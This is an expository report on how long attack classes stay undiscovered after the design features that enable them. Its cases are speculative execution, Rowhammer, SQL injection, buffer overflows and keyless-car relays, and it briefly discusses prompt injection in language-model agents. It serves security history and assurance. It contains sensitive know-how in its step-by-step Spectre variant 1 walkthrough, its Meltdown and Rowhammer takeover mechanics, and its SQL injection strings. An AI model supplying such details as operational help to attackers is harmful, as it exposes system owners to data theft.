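# How long attack classes stay undiscovered after the design that makes them possible

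## Attack classes and the features that make them possible

Some attacks on computer systems are possible only because of a design decision that the systems' makers took years earlier, usually for reasons unrelated to security. In November 1995 Intel launched the Pentium Pro, a processor that ran instructions before establishing whether the program needed them, and discarded the results if it did not. This technique, called speculative execution, makes processors faster. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), designers assumed that the discarded work could do no harm. In January 2018, about 22 years after the launch, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that recover secret data from the traces this work leaves.

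The feature was in plain view for all of those 22 years. How long do attacks of this kind usually stay undiscovered, and why does the first discovery take so long? The answers matter for any system that people already depend on, and particularly for AI systems built around language models, which many people use but which are only a few years old.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that an attacker can use to damage confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) or availability (the system stops working). NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly known flaw a number and ties it to specific versions of the code. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. *Explaining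 Security Lingo*, a guide from the Linux company Red Hat, states that a flaw nobody knows how to reach normally gets no CVE number, so a weakness is usually not listed until somebody works out how to use it.

An attack class is a general way of breaking a kind of system, and it applies to many products. In SQL injection, for example, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and a visitor who types the right punctuation changes what the command does. Any site that builds its commands this way is open to the attack. SQL injection is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general faults kept by security specialists. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that each entry identifies a type of vulnerability, whereas a CVE number identifies a single flaw in a single product.

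The division between the two registers is imperfect. Spectre affects billions of devices with processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, yet it has two CVE numbers, as two ordinary bugs would. This report also differs in vocabulary from MITRE, which maintains both lists. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses "class" and "variant" for levels of abstraction in its catalogue. In this report, a variant is a further attack in an already disclosed class, using a different component or path.

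The enabling feature of an attack class is the design decision without which the class could not exist. One way to identify it is to imagine the design without a given feature and ask whether the attack would still work. Spectre, as its discoverers demonstrated it, reads secrets from the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. But Kocher and colleagues concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculative work could leak information, so a processor with a redesigned cache might still be open to another version of the attack. The enabling feature is therefore speculation rather than the cache, because a processor that never speculated would not be open to any version.

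Makers can seldom just remove such a feature once the attack is public, because customers bought the product partly for it. In the abstract of *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) announce a way to read a computer's protected memory using out-of-order execution, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready. The same abstract calls out-of-order execution "an indispensable performance feature".

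### An example: keyless cars

Keyless cars illustrate the difference between a bug and an attack class, and the example requires no knowledge of processors. From 1999 manufacturers sold cars that open and start while the key stays in the driver's pocket. The car sends a low-frequency radio signal that reaches a metre or two. A key that picks it up computes a coded reply and sends it back on another frequency, and the doors unlock if the reply is correct. A similar exchange inside the cabin allows the engine to start.

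If one manufacturer's keys gave predictable replies, that would be a bug. Thieves could open that manufacturer's cars but not other makes, and the manufacturer would correct the chip.

*Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) demonstrated an attack that worked on ten models from eight manufacturers, with the key up to 50 metres from the car and out of sight of it. The researchers held one loop antenna near the car's door handle and another near the key, and joined the two with a cable, adding an amplifier where needed. The cable carried the car's signal to the key, the key replied as if it were beside the car, and the door opened. A second version replaced the cable with a radio link. The equipment cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars.

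Stronger cryptography would have made no difference, because the thief does not need to read or alter the messages, and the reply really does come from the genuine key. The design fails because it relies on the assumption that a key that can communicate with the car is close by, which is sound only as long as nobody is trying to cheat. MITRE's glossary calls this a "reliance", meaning a security-relevant assumption that some resource or behaviour has a given property. Every manufacturer that copied the feature also copied the reliance, so the attack worked across makes that may have had no code in common.

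The remedy has to be as general as the attack. Francillon and colleagues suggested precautions that owners could take immediately, but these also disabled the keyless function. For a lasting fix, they outlined a new system based on distance bounding, in which the car times the key's reply precisely enough to set an upper limit on the key's distance.

### What a test suite covers

In 2005, a keyless car could have passed all of a careful manufacturer's tests and still been stolen by a thief with two antennas and a cable. The tests might have confirmed that the right key opened the door, and that the door stayed shut for the wrong key, for a recording of an earlier reply, and when the right key was fifty metres away. None would have checked what happened when equipment between the car and the key relayed their signals.

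This is the main reason the distinction between class and bug matters for assurance, the work of establishing that a system is safe enough to use. People write tests for the kinds of failure they know about. Passing many of these tests is good evidence about those kinds, but very weak evidence about a class that nobody on the team has heard of. Automated tools that feed random input to a program can find individual faults that no one predicted, but they need a rule for recognising a failure, usually that the program crashes. In a relay attack, the car works exactly as designed, so there is no crash to detect.

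Attack classes are also hard to find because unwritten assumptions are hard to put on a list of things to check. According to MITRE's glossary, a product's security policy, the set of behaviours that count as valid, is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. The whole design could depend on the assumption that "the key is near if it answers" without any manufacturer writing it down.

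Mathematical proofs of a program's safety have a similar limit. Kocher and colleagues list proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof of its own safety, among the techniques that assume the processor executes programs faithfully, including their safety checks. Speculative execution breaks that assumption. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' public website about the attacks, says that Spectre can make error-free programs that follow best practice leak their secrets, and that the recommended safety checks may even make a program more vulnerable. A proof about a program holds for the machine described in the proof, and for 22 years hardly anyone had reason to ask whether real machines matched that description.

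An attack class can be missing from one industry's tests even though another industry already has a name for it. Francillon and colleagues describe relaying as a well-known attack on communication systems, with earlier demonstrations on credit card payments. Someone had already suggested in print that keyless cars might be vulnerable too, though it was unclear whether the attack would work on real ones.

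### Side channels

Several of the attack classes that stayed undiscovered longest use side channels. A side channel is information that leaks through a computation's timing or physical effects rather than its output. NIST's glossary entry *side channel* lists execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations as examples, and states that such attacks most often aim to extract sensitive information, including cryptographic keys. According to Kocher and colleagues, researchers have studied such attacks since the late 1990s and have extracted keys from the noise a machine makes.

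Attacks that measure power use or sound need equipment to do so. Others need only a program running on the same computer as the victim, which is common in cloud data centres and web browsers. The standard method is to time the cache. Reading data is faster when it is already in the cache, so a program that shares a cache with another can time its own reads and infer what the other program has just been using.

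Ordinary functional testing almost never reveals side-channel vulnerabilities, because it checks whether a program's output is correct, and in a side-channel attack it is. Lipp and colleagues locate the Meltdown problem in the microarchitecture, the hardware that carries out the computation, rather than in the architecture, the abstract definition of what the processor should compute. Programmers mostly work with the architecture alone.

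### What to know about language models

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and calculates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It produces an answer one token at a time by repeating this calculation. Developers make a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its numerical parameters, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same parameters further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as sample conversations or ratings of the model's answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules at either stage. Developers find out what it does largely by running it, so they depend on tests more than the makers of a car lock do.

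A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. It may contain the developer's standing instructions, a user's question and a web page that the user wants summarised, all in one stream of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and ends, and fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the parts differently, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. By contrast, an ordinary processor has a hardware barrier. Lipp and colleagues explain that a bit determines whether a user's program may read a given page of the operating system's memory, though Meltdown bypassed this protection. A prompt has no such bit, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, a model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction.

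Many products now run the model as an agent, which means it can call tools. The model writes a request, for example to search the web, run code or send an email. A surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Text from strangers therefore enters the prompt in the middle of a task, and what the model writes next has effects outside the conversation.

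The single stream, the two stages of training and the use of tools are all design decisions, and each can be the enabling feature of some attack class. A language model can also do damage without an attacker, for instance when it invents a court case and a lawyer cites it. The wider term "failure class" means a general way in which an AI system goes wrong, with or without an attacker.

### The discovery lag and systems already in use

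The discovery lag of an attack class is the time between a start date and an end date. The start may be when the enabling feature first existed, when people deployed it, or when exploiting it became feasible. The end may be the first published hint, the first working attack, or the point when security practitioners treat the class as a standard threat. The lag depends on which dates are used, so a figure means little without them. For keyless cars, the lag from first sale to working attack is about twelve years, but the lag from first sale to the first published hint is shorter.

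The lag also covers only public knowledge, and some people may know of an attack much earlier. Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, recounts the response to his discovery that anyone with one lock from a master-keyed building and its ordinary key could derive the master key for the whole system. Angry locksmiths wrote to him, most of them arguing both that everyone already knew this and that it was far too dangerous to publish. According to what he heard, the trade had known for over half a century and had not warned its customers. A long lag should therefore not reassure a system's owner, who may be the last to learn of the weakness.

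While an attack class stays undiscovered, people keep buying products that are vulnerable to it. Blaze points out that lock designs resistant to the attack existed but died out in the marketplace, while customers unaware of the risk bought weaker ones. Vulnerable processors were even harder to avoid. The official advice in January 2018 was to replace the affected hardware. In *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, Schneier called this unworkable because nearly every major processor of the previous 20 years was vulnerable to some form of the attacks and there was nothing else to buy. He added that the patch for Meltdown could reduce a machine's performance by almost a third. *Meltdown and Spectre* states that exploitation leaves no trace in traditional log files, and it answers "We don't know" to the question of whether anyone had already used the attacks.

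Operators usually judge how far to trust a system by its record, so it matters how long new attack classes take to discover. If they typically came to light within a few months of deployment, a cautious operator could run a trial long enough to expose them and then rely on the system with some confidence. But if discovery typically takes ten or twenty years, no realistic trial would be long enough. In its early years, a badly flawed design looks the same from outside as a sound one, so the operator has to plan for new classes to be discovered when the system is already in service and hard to remove.

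## How the start and end of a lag are dated

Few attack classes have clear start and end dates, so two careful people can calculate lags for the same class that differ by decades without either making an error. Engineers often describe a feature years before a company sells it, more years pass before most people own a product that contains it, and an attack may stay impossible until some further condition holds. Discovery can take just as long. The lag for speculative execution looks easier to measure than most, at about 22 years from the Pentium Pro to the publication of Spectre and Meltdown.

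### Start dates: Rowhammer

Rowhammer is an attack on DRAM, the main memory of almost every computer. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read anything in a row, the computer raises the voltage on a wire that runs along the row, called the wordline, and then lowers it. The charges leak away on their own, so the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds to restore them.

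Switching a wordline on and off slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, and some of their cells then leak charge faster. Doing this once is harmless, but if a program makes the computer open and close one row more than a hundred thousand times between two refreshes, a susceptible cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to change value. The program has not written to that cell and may not even have permission to read it.

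Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, measured how common the problem was. They attached 129 memory modules, made by three manufacturers between 2008 and early 2014, to programmable test boards in a heated chamber. They filled each module with alternating rows of zeros and ones, opened and closed one row every 55 nanoseconds for longer than a refresh period, did the same to every other row, and then looked for changed bits. They found errors in 110 modules (85 per cent), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most fragile module they examined closely, 139,000 openings were enough to cause an error, which takes about 8 milliseconds at that pace.

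The same researchers showed that a program running on an ordinary computer could do this. Their program was a few lines long and needed no special privileges. It alternately read two addresses in different rows and cleared the cache each time, so that every read reached the memory chips. On three Intel processors, it flipped between 16,000 and 23,000 bits in a two-gigabyte module. A control version that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open throughout. The flips are therefore caused by opening and closing rows rather than by reading itself.

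One possible start for the lag is the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, which most histories date to 1970. According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers had known about disturbance between cells since that chip. They isolated the cells better and screened finished chips for the fault. A 1999 paper describes one factory test, called "hammer", that wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked its neighbours. This test was far too gentle for later chips, since the fragile module needed 139,000 openings, more than a hundred times as many.

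Those later chips provide a second possible start date. The oldest module with errors was made in week 26 of 2010. The other two manufacturers' first affected modules date from weeks 24 and 37 of 2011, and none of the sixteen modules made before these dates had errors. The dates coincide with new versions of the chips, which Kim and colleagues interpret as moves to a finer manufacturing process. On this evidence, the last necessary condition, cells small and close enough to disturb one another this badly, was met from about mid-2010. The evidence for that date is thin because only three of the sixteen clean modules came from the manufacturer with the earliest errors, and a larger sample might move the date somewhat earlier.

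The end date is less open to argument. In March 2015, *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges* (Seaborn and Dullien, 2015) presented an attack that took over a computer. The attacking program fills most of the memory with page tables, the lists in which the operating system records what memory each program may use. It then hammers memory until a bit flips in one entry. With luck, the altered entry points to one of the program's own page tables, so the program can change its own permissions and give itself access to all of physical memory. Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, but warned that the sample was too small to be representative.

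This attack appeared about 44 years after the first DRAM chip, but less than five years after the first vulnerable modules. The longer figure measures how long engineers dealt with a physical effect before anyone publicly exploited it. The shorter figure is a fairer measure of how fast researchers work, because nobody in 1990 could have demonstrated the attack on chips that did not yet have the weakness.

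One could also start the lag in 2012, since every module in the sample from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. A mass-deployment date like this is useful for estimating harm, and it marks when any curious person was likely to have an affected machine. But starting the lag there leaves out the two previous years, when some buyers were already exposed.

### End dates: SQL injection

SQL injection involves no physics, and the harder choice lies at the other end of the lag. rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, explained it with a telephone directory on a website. A visitor types a number and the site looks up the name. The site's program holds an unfinished command in SQL, the language that most databases use, and pastes the visitor's entry onto the end:

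`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

Now suppose that the visitor types a few words after the number:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212 select * from table1`

The database receives one line of text that doesn't show which words came from the programmer and which from the visitor. It runs the visitor's data as code, executing two commands, the second of which fetches a table that the site's owner never meant to offer.

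Some of Microsoft's web software already had a partial defence. It put text entries inside quotation marks and doubled any quotation mark the visitor typed, so that the visitor could not close the quotation early. But SQL numbers are written without quotation marks, so the defence did not protect fields that held a number, such as a telephone number. According to rain.forest.puppy, a colleague reported this to Microsoft and was told it was not a problem.

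The usual start date for SQL injection is about 1993, when web forms and CGI arrived. CGI is a convention by which a web server passes a visitor's entries to another program. But Damele (2009) points out that the flaw can affect any application that queries a database in SQL, whether or not it is on the web. Since the attack works without the web, the web is not the enabling feature by the test for such features. The enabling feature is the practice of putting the programmer's instructions and the user's data into one string, which dates from roughly 1979, when companies began selling SQL databases. The web exposed the flaw to strangers. A clerk at a company terminal could in principle have carried out the same attack in 1985, but the clerk could have been identified and fired. The public could reach the feature from roughly 1993 at the earliest, though websites with a database behind them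 may have become common only some time after that.

The article about the telephone directory appeared on 25 December 1998 in *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. Whether that date counts as the discovery depends on whether the article gave a working attack or only a hint, and it has features of both. The author, whom Damele identifies as Jeff Forristal, gave inputs that anyone could copy and had tried the technique on a real product, Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5. But he held back the more damaging examples, named no site that he had broken into, and asked readers whether other makers' databases had the same weakness. The technique takes up one part of an article on assorted faults in web servers, which never uses the term "SQL injection".

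Stronger demonstrations followed. In May 1999, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* (Astley and Rain Forest Puppy) described how commands hidden in a database query could give a remote attacker full control of a Windows web server. In February 2000, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) described an attack on the live PacketStorm website through its discussion-forum software. This last date is the hardest to dispute if the attack must be on a real system in public use. The candidates for the first working attack are only fourteen months apart, so the choice among them matters little here.

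General recognition is much harder to date because no single event marks it. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a 2001 paper for a Black Hat security conference, Litchfield complained that the flaw was still all too common because of poor understanding or "complete ignorance". Practitioners had not yet settled on a name. *SQL insertion*, an undated write-up of work by the researcher Haroon Meer, says people had touched on the topic but never studied it in depth. Later writing treats the flaw as well known. The columnist in eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*, also undated, admits to having written vulnerable code, says the practice was by then widely known to be unsafe, and asks "who knew at the time?" By 2009 Damele could call the flaw a common problem of web applications as a matter of course. Recognition came somewhere between 2001 and 2009, and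 these sources don't support a more exact date.

This problem can be avoided by choosing a visible sign of recognition and naming it. For Rowhammer, Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that after the 2014 paper, developers of memory-testing programs added Rowhammer tests at once, and almost all system vendors soon raised the refresh rates of machines already in use. Yet SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the largest DRAM makers, did not publish papers on their own solutions until 2023, nine years after the original paper. Because these dates differ so much, it is also necessary to state whose recognition the chosen sign marks.

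### Buffer overflows and the trouble with first hints

A program that reads input sets aside memory, called a buffer, to hold it. If the programmer forgot to check the input's length, an input that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to the buffer. That may include the information that determines which instruction the program runs next, so a carefully built input can make the program run the attacker's own instructions. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, explains that attackers typically choose a program with high privileges because controlling it can give them control of the whole machine.

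BRG's *Nervous System*, a history of the buffer overflow attack, traces the first printed outline of the threat to an October 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. Its author, James P. Anderson, described code that did not check the addresses it copied from and to, which let a user overwrite parts of the monitor, the controlling core of the operating system, and seize the machine. *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the Shostack + Friends security blog, quotes this passage as proof that people understood the attack by 1972 at the latest. That reading is generous, because the passage describes unchecked addresses, which are closely related to an input too long for its buffer but not the same fault. Still, the passage counts as a first hint because it describes both the missing check and the injected code.

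The hint is older than the earliest vulnerable program with a firm date, the 1973 version of `su`, a Unix program that lets a user take on another user's identity. HackingPassion, another blog, reproduces its code, which reserves room for a password of 100 characters but never checks whether the user has typed more. A longer entry crashes the program, which shows that the weakness was present, although a crash alone is not an attack. The first well-known attack came in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, got into computers by overflowing a buffer in a Unix network service called `fingerd`. In 1996, a writer using the name Aleph One published a step-by-step tutorial in *Phrack*. Shostack + Friends credits his open discussion with bringing protective measures into compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs.

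Public knowledge of buffer overflows could be dated to 1972 or to 1988. Guninski (2006), in *Re: 18th anniversary of Internet worm*, asked a security mailing list for the first provable public announcement that attackers could exploit them. One participant concluded that even security specialists hardly knew of the problem before the 1988 worm. Another replied with Anderson's 1972 report, and held that at least some communities had known and used the technique by then. Both may be right, because a report can be in print for sixteen years without reaching the people who write programs. The date of a hint shows only when somebody wrote an idea down, and others may not have been able to act on it until later.

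Hindsight also makes the first hint hard to date. Once a class is famous, people search old papers for signs of it, and the date of the first hint moves earlier as they find them. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper by Govindavajhala and Appel, who used random memory errors to break out of a Java virtual machine, a software layer meant to confine the programs inside it. If their result counts as the first hint of Rowhammer, it came seven years before the first known vulnerable module, which makes the lag negative.

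A stricter test avoids such results by requiring a hint to connect the weakness with the feature in question. Random memory errors would not count as a hint of Rowhammer, in which a program causes errors by hammering a row. Under this test, the first hint of Rowhammer dates from 2013, when, according to Kim and colleagues, a test-equipment company publicly discussed "row hammer" in connection with the coming generation of DRAM. That hint concerned only the effect, not its security implications. Seaborn and Dullien reviewed the public material on the subject and found no discussion of security outside the 2014 paper.

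### When the makers know first

Every end date so far is a publication date, and someone may have known earlier, as the locksmiths apparently did in Blaze's case. Patent filings document such earlier knowledge of Rowhammer. Intel filed several applications on "row hammer" in 2012, and the first became public only in January 2014, while the paper by Kim and colleagues was under review. Mutlu, a coauthor of that paper, recalls that his group set out to study the problem in the summer of 2012 and submitted its results in May 2013, but the submission was rejected. The paper came out in 2014. Part of the measured lag is therefore time spent on patent processing and peer review.

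The industry had not necessarily discovered the attack in 2012. Manufacturers understood much of the physics. Mutlu and Kim (2019) report in *RowHammer* that at least two major manufacturers confirmed all three mechanisms that academics had proposed as possible causes. But Seaborn and Dullien suspect that vendors saw only a reliability problem, and they argue that more public discussion might have exposed the security problem sooner. The abstract of their 2015 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, adds that most people still saw only a reliability problem even after the 2014 paper had raised the possibility of an attack. The randomness of the bit flips seems to have convinced them that an attack would be impractical.

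Someone may find a weakness before it is published, so a lag that ends with publication is an upper limit on the time to first discovery. It is usually impossible to know how much earlier that discovery came. For the owner of a vulnerable computer, the publication date is still the relevant one, because the owner could do little before then.

### A rule for reporting lags

The table gives the shortest and longest reasonably defensible lags for each class. Its last column uses the same start and end events for all three classes.

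| Attack class | Shortest defensible lag | Longest defensible lag | First exploitable product to first working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | About 3 years: first vulnerable modules (2010) to public mention of "row hammer" (2013) | About 44 years: first commercial DRAM chip (1970) to takeover of a computer (2015) | Under 5 years (2010 to 2015) |
| SQL injection | About 5 years: web forms and CGI (about 1993) to the *Phrack* article (1998) | At least 22 years: commercial SQL databases (about 1979) to general recognition (2001 or later) | 5 to 7 years (about 1993 to 1998 or 2000) |
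| Buffer overflow | None: the first hint (1972) is older than the earliest dated program (1973) | About 23 years: Unix `su` (1973) to the tutorial (1996) | About 15 years (1973 to 1988) |

Older programs than `su` very probably had unchecked buffers too, so the 23 years could grow.

The choice of dates changes both the length of the lags and the ranking of the cases. Rowhammer took by far the longest of the three to discover when measured by the longest defensible lag, but the shortest when measured by the last column, where buffer overflows took at least three times as long. Anyone who picked a start date freely for each case could make almost any trend appear, such as researchers getting quicker or hardware flaws staying hidden longer than software flaws.

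A lag should be reported with the two events it is measured between. For Rowhammer, that means writing "44 years, from the first commercial DRAM chip in 1970 to the first published takeover of a computer in 2015" rather than "undiscovered for 44 years", so that readers can check the figure or substitute a different starting event. If an event's date is only approximate, as it is for web forms here, the lag should be given with the same uncertainty. Comparisons between attack classes should use the same pair of events throughout.

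Which pair of dates to use depends on the purpose. Someone studying how well designers foresee the consequences of a feature should count from the feature's first appearance to the first hint. An operator who wants to know how long a system may run with an unknown weakness should count from the first exploitable product to the first working attack. Other people can verify both dates in the second pair by testing an old product and repeating the attack. But the start date usually becomes known only afterwards, when someone thinks to test old products, and a class that nobody has found yet has neither date. The 22 years for speculative execution and the twelve for keyless cars both run from the first product that researchers have singled out to a published working attack, so they belong with the figures in the last column, not with Rowhammer's 44.

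## Speculative execution: from the 1990s to 2018

Most of the ideas behind Spectre and Meltdown were published years before anyone combined them. Some are older than the Pentium Pro, and a 2006 paper connects speculation with information leaks. Whether any of these texts counts as a first hint depends on how the two attacks work. Both exploit techniques that processors use to avoid waiting for memory.

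### How a processor avoids waiting

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, long enough for a processor to run hundreds of other instructions. Caches make this wait less frequent. When a program reads an address, the processor copies the surrounding block of memory into a cache, so that the next read from that block is fast. The block is called a line and is typically 64 or 128 bytes long. In a modern Intel processor, each core has its own caches and shares a larger one with the other cores.

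Out-of-order execution uses the remaining waits by letting instructions whose inputs are ready run ahead of earlier ones that are still waiting. The processor then "retires" all of them in program order, and an instruction's result becomes visible to the program only when the instruction retires. The idea is much older than the Pentium Pro. Lipp and colleagues trace it to an algorithm that Tomasulo developed in 1967.

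Processors use branch prediction at forks in a program. Suppose that an `if` statement depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory. The processor predicts the outcome from a record of how recent branches turned out, saves a checkpoint of its registers (the small stores that hold the values in use), and continues along the predicted path. A correct prediction saves the time the processor would have spent waiting. If the prediction was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and discards the work.

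Kocher and colleagues call the discarded instructions "transient". Restoring the checkpoint undoes their effect on the registers but not on the caches. If a transient instruction read from an address, the line containing that address stays in the cache.

Both attacks can use a technique called Flush+Reload to detect this trace. The attacker removes a line from the cache with the `clflush` instruction, waits, and then times a read of the same line. A fast read means something else read the line in the meantime.

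### Spectre variant 1

The first form of Spectre starts from an ordinary safety check:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The program containing this code also holds a secret, and an outsider supplies the number `x`. The first line checks that `x` points inside a list called `array1`. The second line looks up that entry, multiplies it by 256 and reads the resulting position in `array2`. The code is safe by the rules of the programming language, because the second line should never run when `x` is too large. In the simplest setting, the attacker can also read `array2`.

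1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of `x`, so that the predictor's record shows the check succeeding.
2. The attacker removes `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache, then supplies an `x` so large that `array1[x]` lies outside the list, at the address of a secret byte.
3. The processor has to wait for `array1_size`. It predicts that the check will succeed and runs the second line in the meantime. If the secret byte is 84, the code for the letter T, the processor reads position 84 × 256 = 21,504 of `array2`, and that line enters the cache.
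4. The value of `array1_size` arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its work, but the line stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 positions that a byte could have selected. Only position 21,504 is fast, so the secret byte is 84.

Multiplying by 256 gives each possible value its own cache line. The attacker can repeat the procedure with other values of `x` to read the rest of the program's memory. The unoptimised example code that Kocher and colleagues published does this at about 10 kilobytes per second. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the memory of the browser running it. In variant 2, the attacker trains a different predictor, which records the destinations of jumps, so that the victim's program briefly runs a code fragment the attacker has chosen.

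Throughout the attack, the processor reads only data that the victim's program has permission to read. The attacker's own program never touches the secret.

### Meltdown

Meltdown targets the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and does not need a suitable piece of code in a victim's program. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space to make switching between programs faster, according to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020). On Linux and OS X, this region gave access to all of the machine's physical memory, and on Windows to a large part of it. Only the permission bit prevented ordinary programs from accessing the region.

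The attacking program tries to read a byte at a kernel address. A vulnerable processor fetches the byte and checks the permission bit, but it does not act on a failed check until the instruction retires. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) describe Meltdown as bypassing access permissions before "a deferred permission check is finished". Meanwhile, the processor passes the byte to the program's next instructions, which multiply it by 4,096 and read that position in the attacker's array. When the first instruction retires, the processor raises an exception, an error that normally ends the program.

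The attacker can put these instructions in a separate process and let it crash, or catch the exception. The attacker can also use TSX, an Intel feature that groups instructions into a transaction. If one of them fails, the processor cancels the whole group without raising an exception. With all three methods, the trace remains in the cache. In a preliminary experiment, Lipp and colleagues set the value to 84 and had the processor read the array only during out-of-order execution. They then timed reads of all 256 possible positions and found only position 84 in the cache.

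The attack is a race between the transient instructions and the exception, so its speed depends on how quickly the processor loads the secret. When the secret was in the cache nearest the core, Lipp and colleagues read up to 582 kilobytes per second on one processor, with an error rate as low as 0.003 per cent. On another, the rate fell to 12.4 kilobytes per second when the data was only in the shared cache. When the data was in no cache, most systems yielded less than 10 bytes per second, but two optimisations raised this to 3.2 kilobytes per second. The paper's overall range is 3.2 to 503 kilobytes per second. At those rates, copying a gigabyte takes between about half an hour and three and a half days.

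Lipp and colleagues couldn't reproduce Meltdown on AMD processors, or on the ARM designs they tried apart from one made by Samsung. Their preliminary experiment did work on AMD and ARM, so these processors also run instructions that follow an illegal read. The researchers suspect that these processors check permissions earlier. If so, Meltdown depends on a late permission check, which is a narrower feature than the speculative execution that enables Spectre. Lipp and colleagues call the late check a reasonable decision for performance, since the forbidden value never becomes visible in any way that the architecture defines.

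### When the lag begins

The lag is 22 years only if the Pentium Pro was vulnerable to these attacks, and the discoverers did not test processors that old. In the abstract of the first Meltdown paper, Lipp and colleagues claim success on Intel designs "since at least 2010". The Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues name as vulnerable to Spectre are also from the 2010s. The discoverers' website describes Intel processors since 1995 as potentially affected, with a few exceptions.

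The direct tests went back only to 2010, which gives a lag of about eight years. Researchers found older memory modules that were not vulnerable to Rowhammer, but nobody involved in the speculative execution findings reported an older out-of-order Intel processor that was immune. The Pentium Pro had caches, branch prediction and out-of-order execution, and its predecessor, the Pentium, already had a counter precise enough to time cache reads. The `clflush` instruction came later, but an attacker can do without it by reading other addresses until they push the line out of the cache. The Pentium Pro's release in November 1995 is therefore a reasonable start date, though it is inferred. Starting from Tomasulo's algorithm in 1967 would give a lag of 51 years, but for most of that time ordinary buyers could not own such a processor.

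### Cache timing before speculation: 1991 to 2005

Researchers first studied timing leaks mainly as covert channels, in which two programs cooperate to pass information that a security policy forbids them to share. The program inside the protected area sends data, for example by filling the cache or leaving it alone, and the program outside receives it by timing its own reads. In a side channel, the victim does not cooperate. Covert channels mostly worried the designers of military systems that held data at several levels of secrecy.

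Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, gave a method for constructing all the channels in a computer system that have the characteristics of timing channels. The work justified protective measures in a system for VAX computers. In one example, two processes use a cache to measure time. Wray thus had the idea behind the receiving half of the later attacks, that one program can get information from the timing of a shared component. He had no way to make a program send information it was not written to send, and the work did not concern speculation.

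The next candidate appeared in May 1995, six months before Intel launched the Pentium Pro. In *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) examined Intel's processor family for use in secure systems. They warned that caches could serve as covert timing channels, and that a program could detect cache hits and misses from instruction timing alone. The speculative execution attacks disclosed in 2018 also used cache timing on Intel processors. But Sibert, Porras and Lindell identified the channel only as a way for cooperating programs to communicate, and the processors whose faults they catalogued, the 80386, 80486 and Pentium, did not execute instructions out of order.

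At least one reader took the idea further. In an April 1996 post to the cypherpunks mailing list, signed "Christian", he summarised the paper, including its collection of 102 reported flaws, eight of which it classed as major security flaws. He added that the Pentium's precise counter could probably help a program attack RSA encryption running in another task, but judged this kind of attack "a bit down on the list of best cost/effort ratios".

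Nine years later, in *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, Percival carried out an attack much like the one in the post. Some Pentium 4 processors ran two programs at once on a single core, with shared caches. Percival first built a covert channel that carried 400 kilobytes per second. He then ran a spy program beside OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it used a 1,024-bit RSA key. The spy program repeatedly filled the cache with its own data and timed how long each part took to reread, which revealed the parts OpenSSL had displaced. From this pattern, Percival could typically recover about 310 of the 512 bits in each of two secret exponents, enough to work out the key.

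Percival's attack used a fast channel on a mass-market processor to spy on OpenSSL without its cooperation, but it revealed only which addresses OpenSSL used in its normal work. Programmers could prevent this, as Percival recommended, by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on the key. Spectre defeats such precautions because a mistaken prediction can make a program perform reads that its code rules out. Percival described out-of-order execution as reordering instructions "subject to maintaining architectural semantics", but did not use it in the attack.

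### From speculation to the kernel: 2006 to 2016

In their 2006 paper *Covert and Side Channels due to Processor Architecture*, Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee listed speculation among the processor features that can create or speed up leaks, and described a covert channel based on it for Intel's Itanium. This was the first text in the series to identify speculation, the feature that makes Spectre possible, as a source of leaks.

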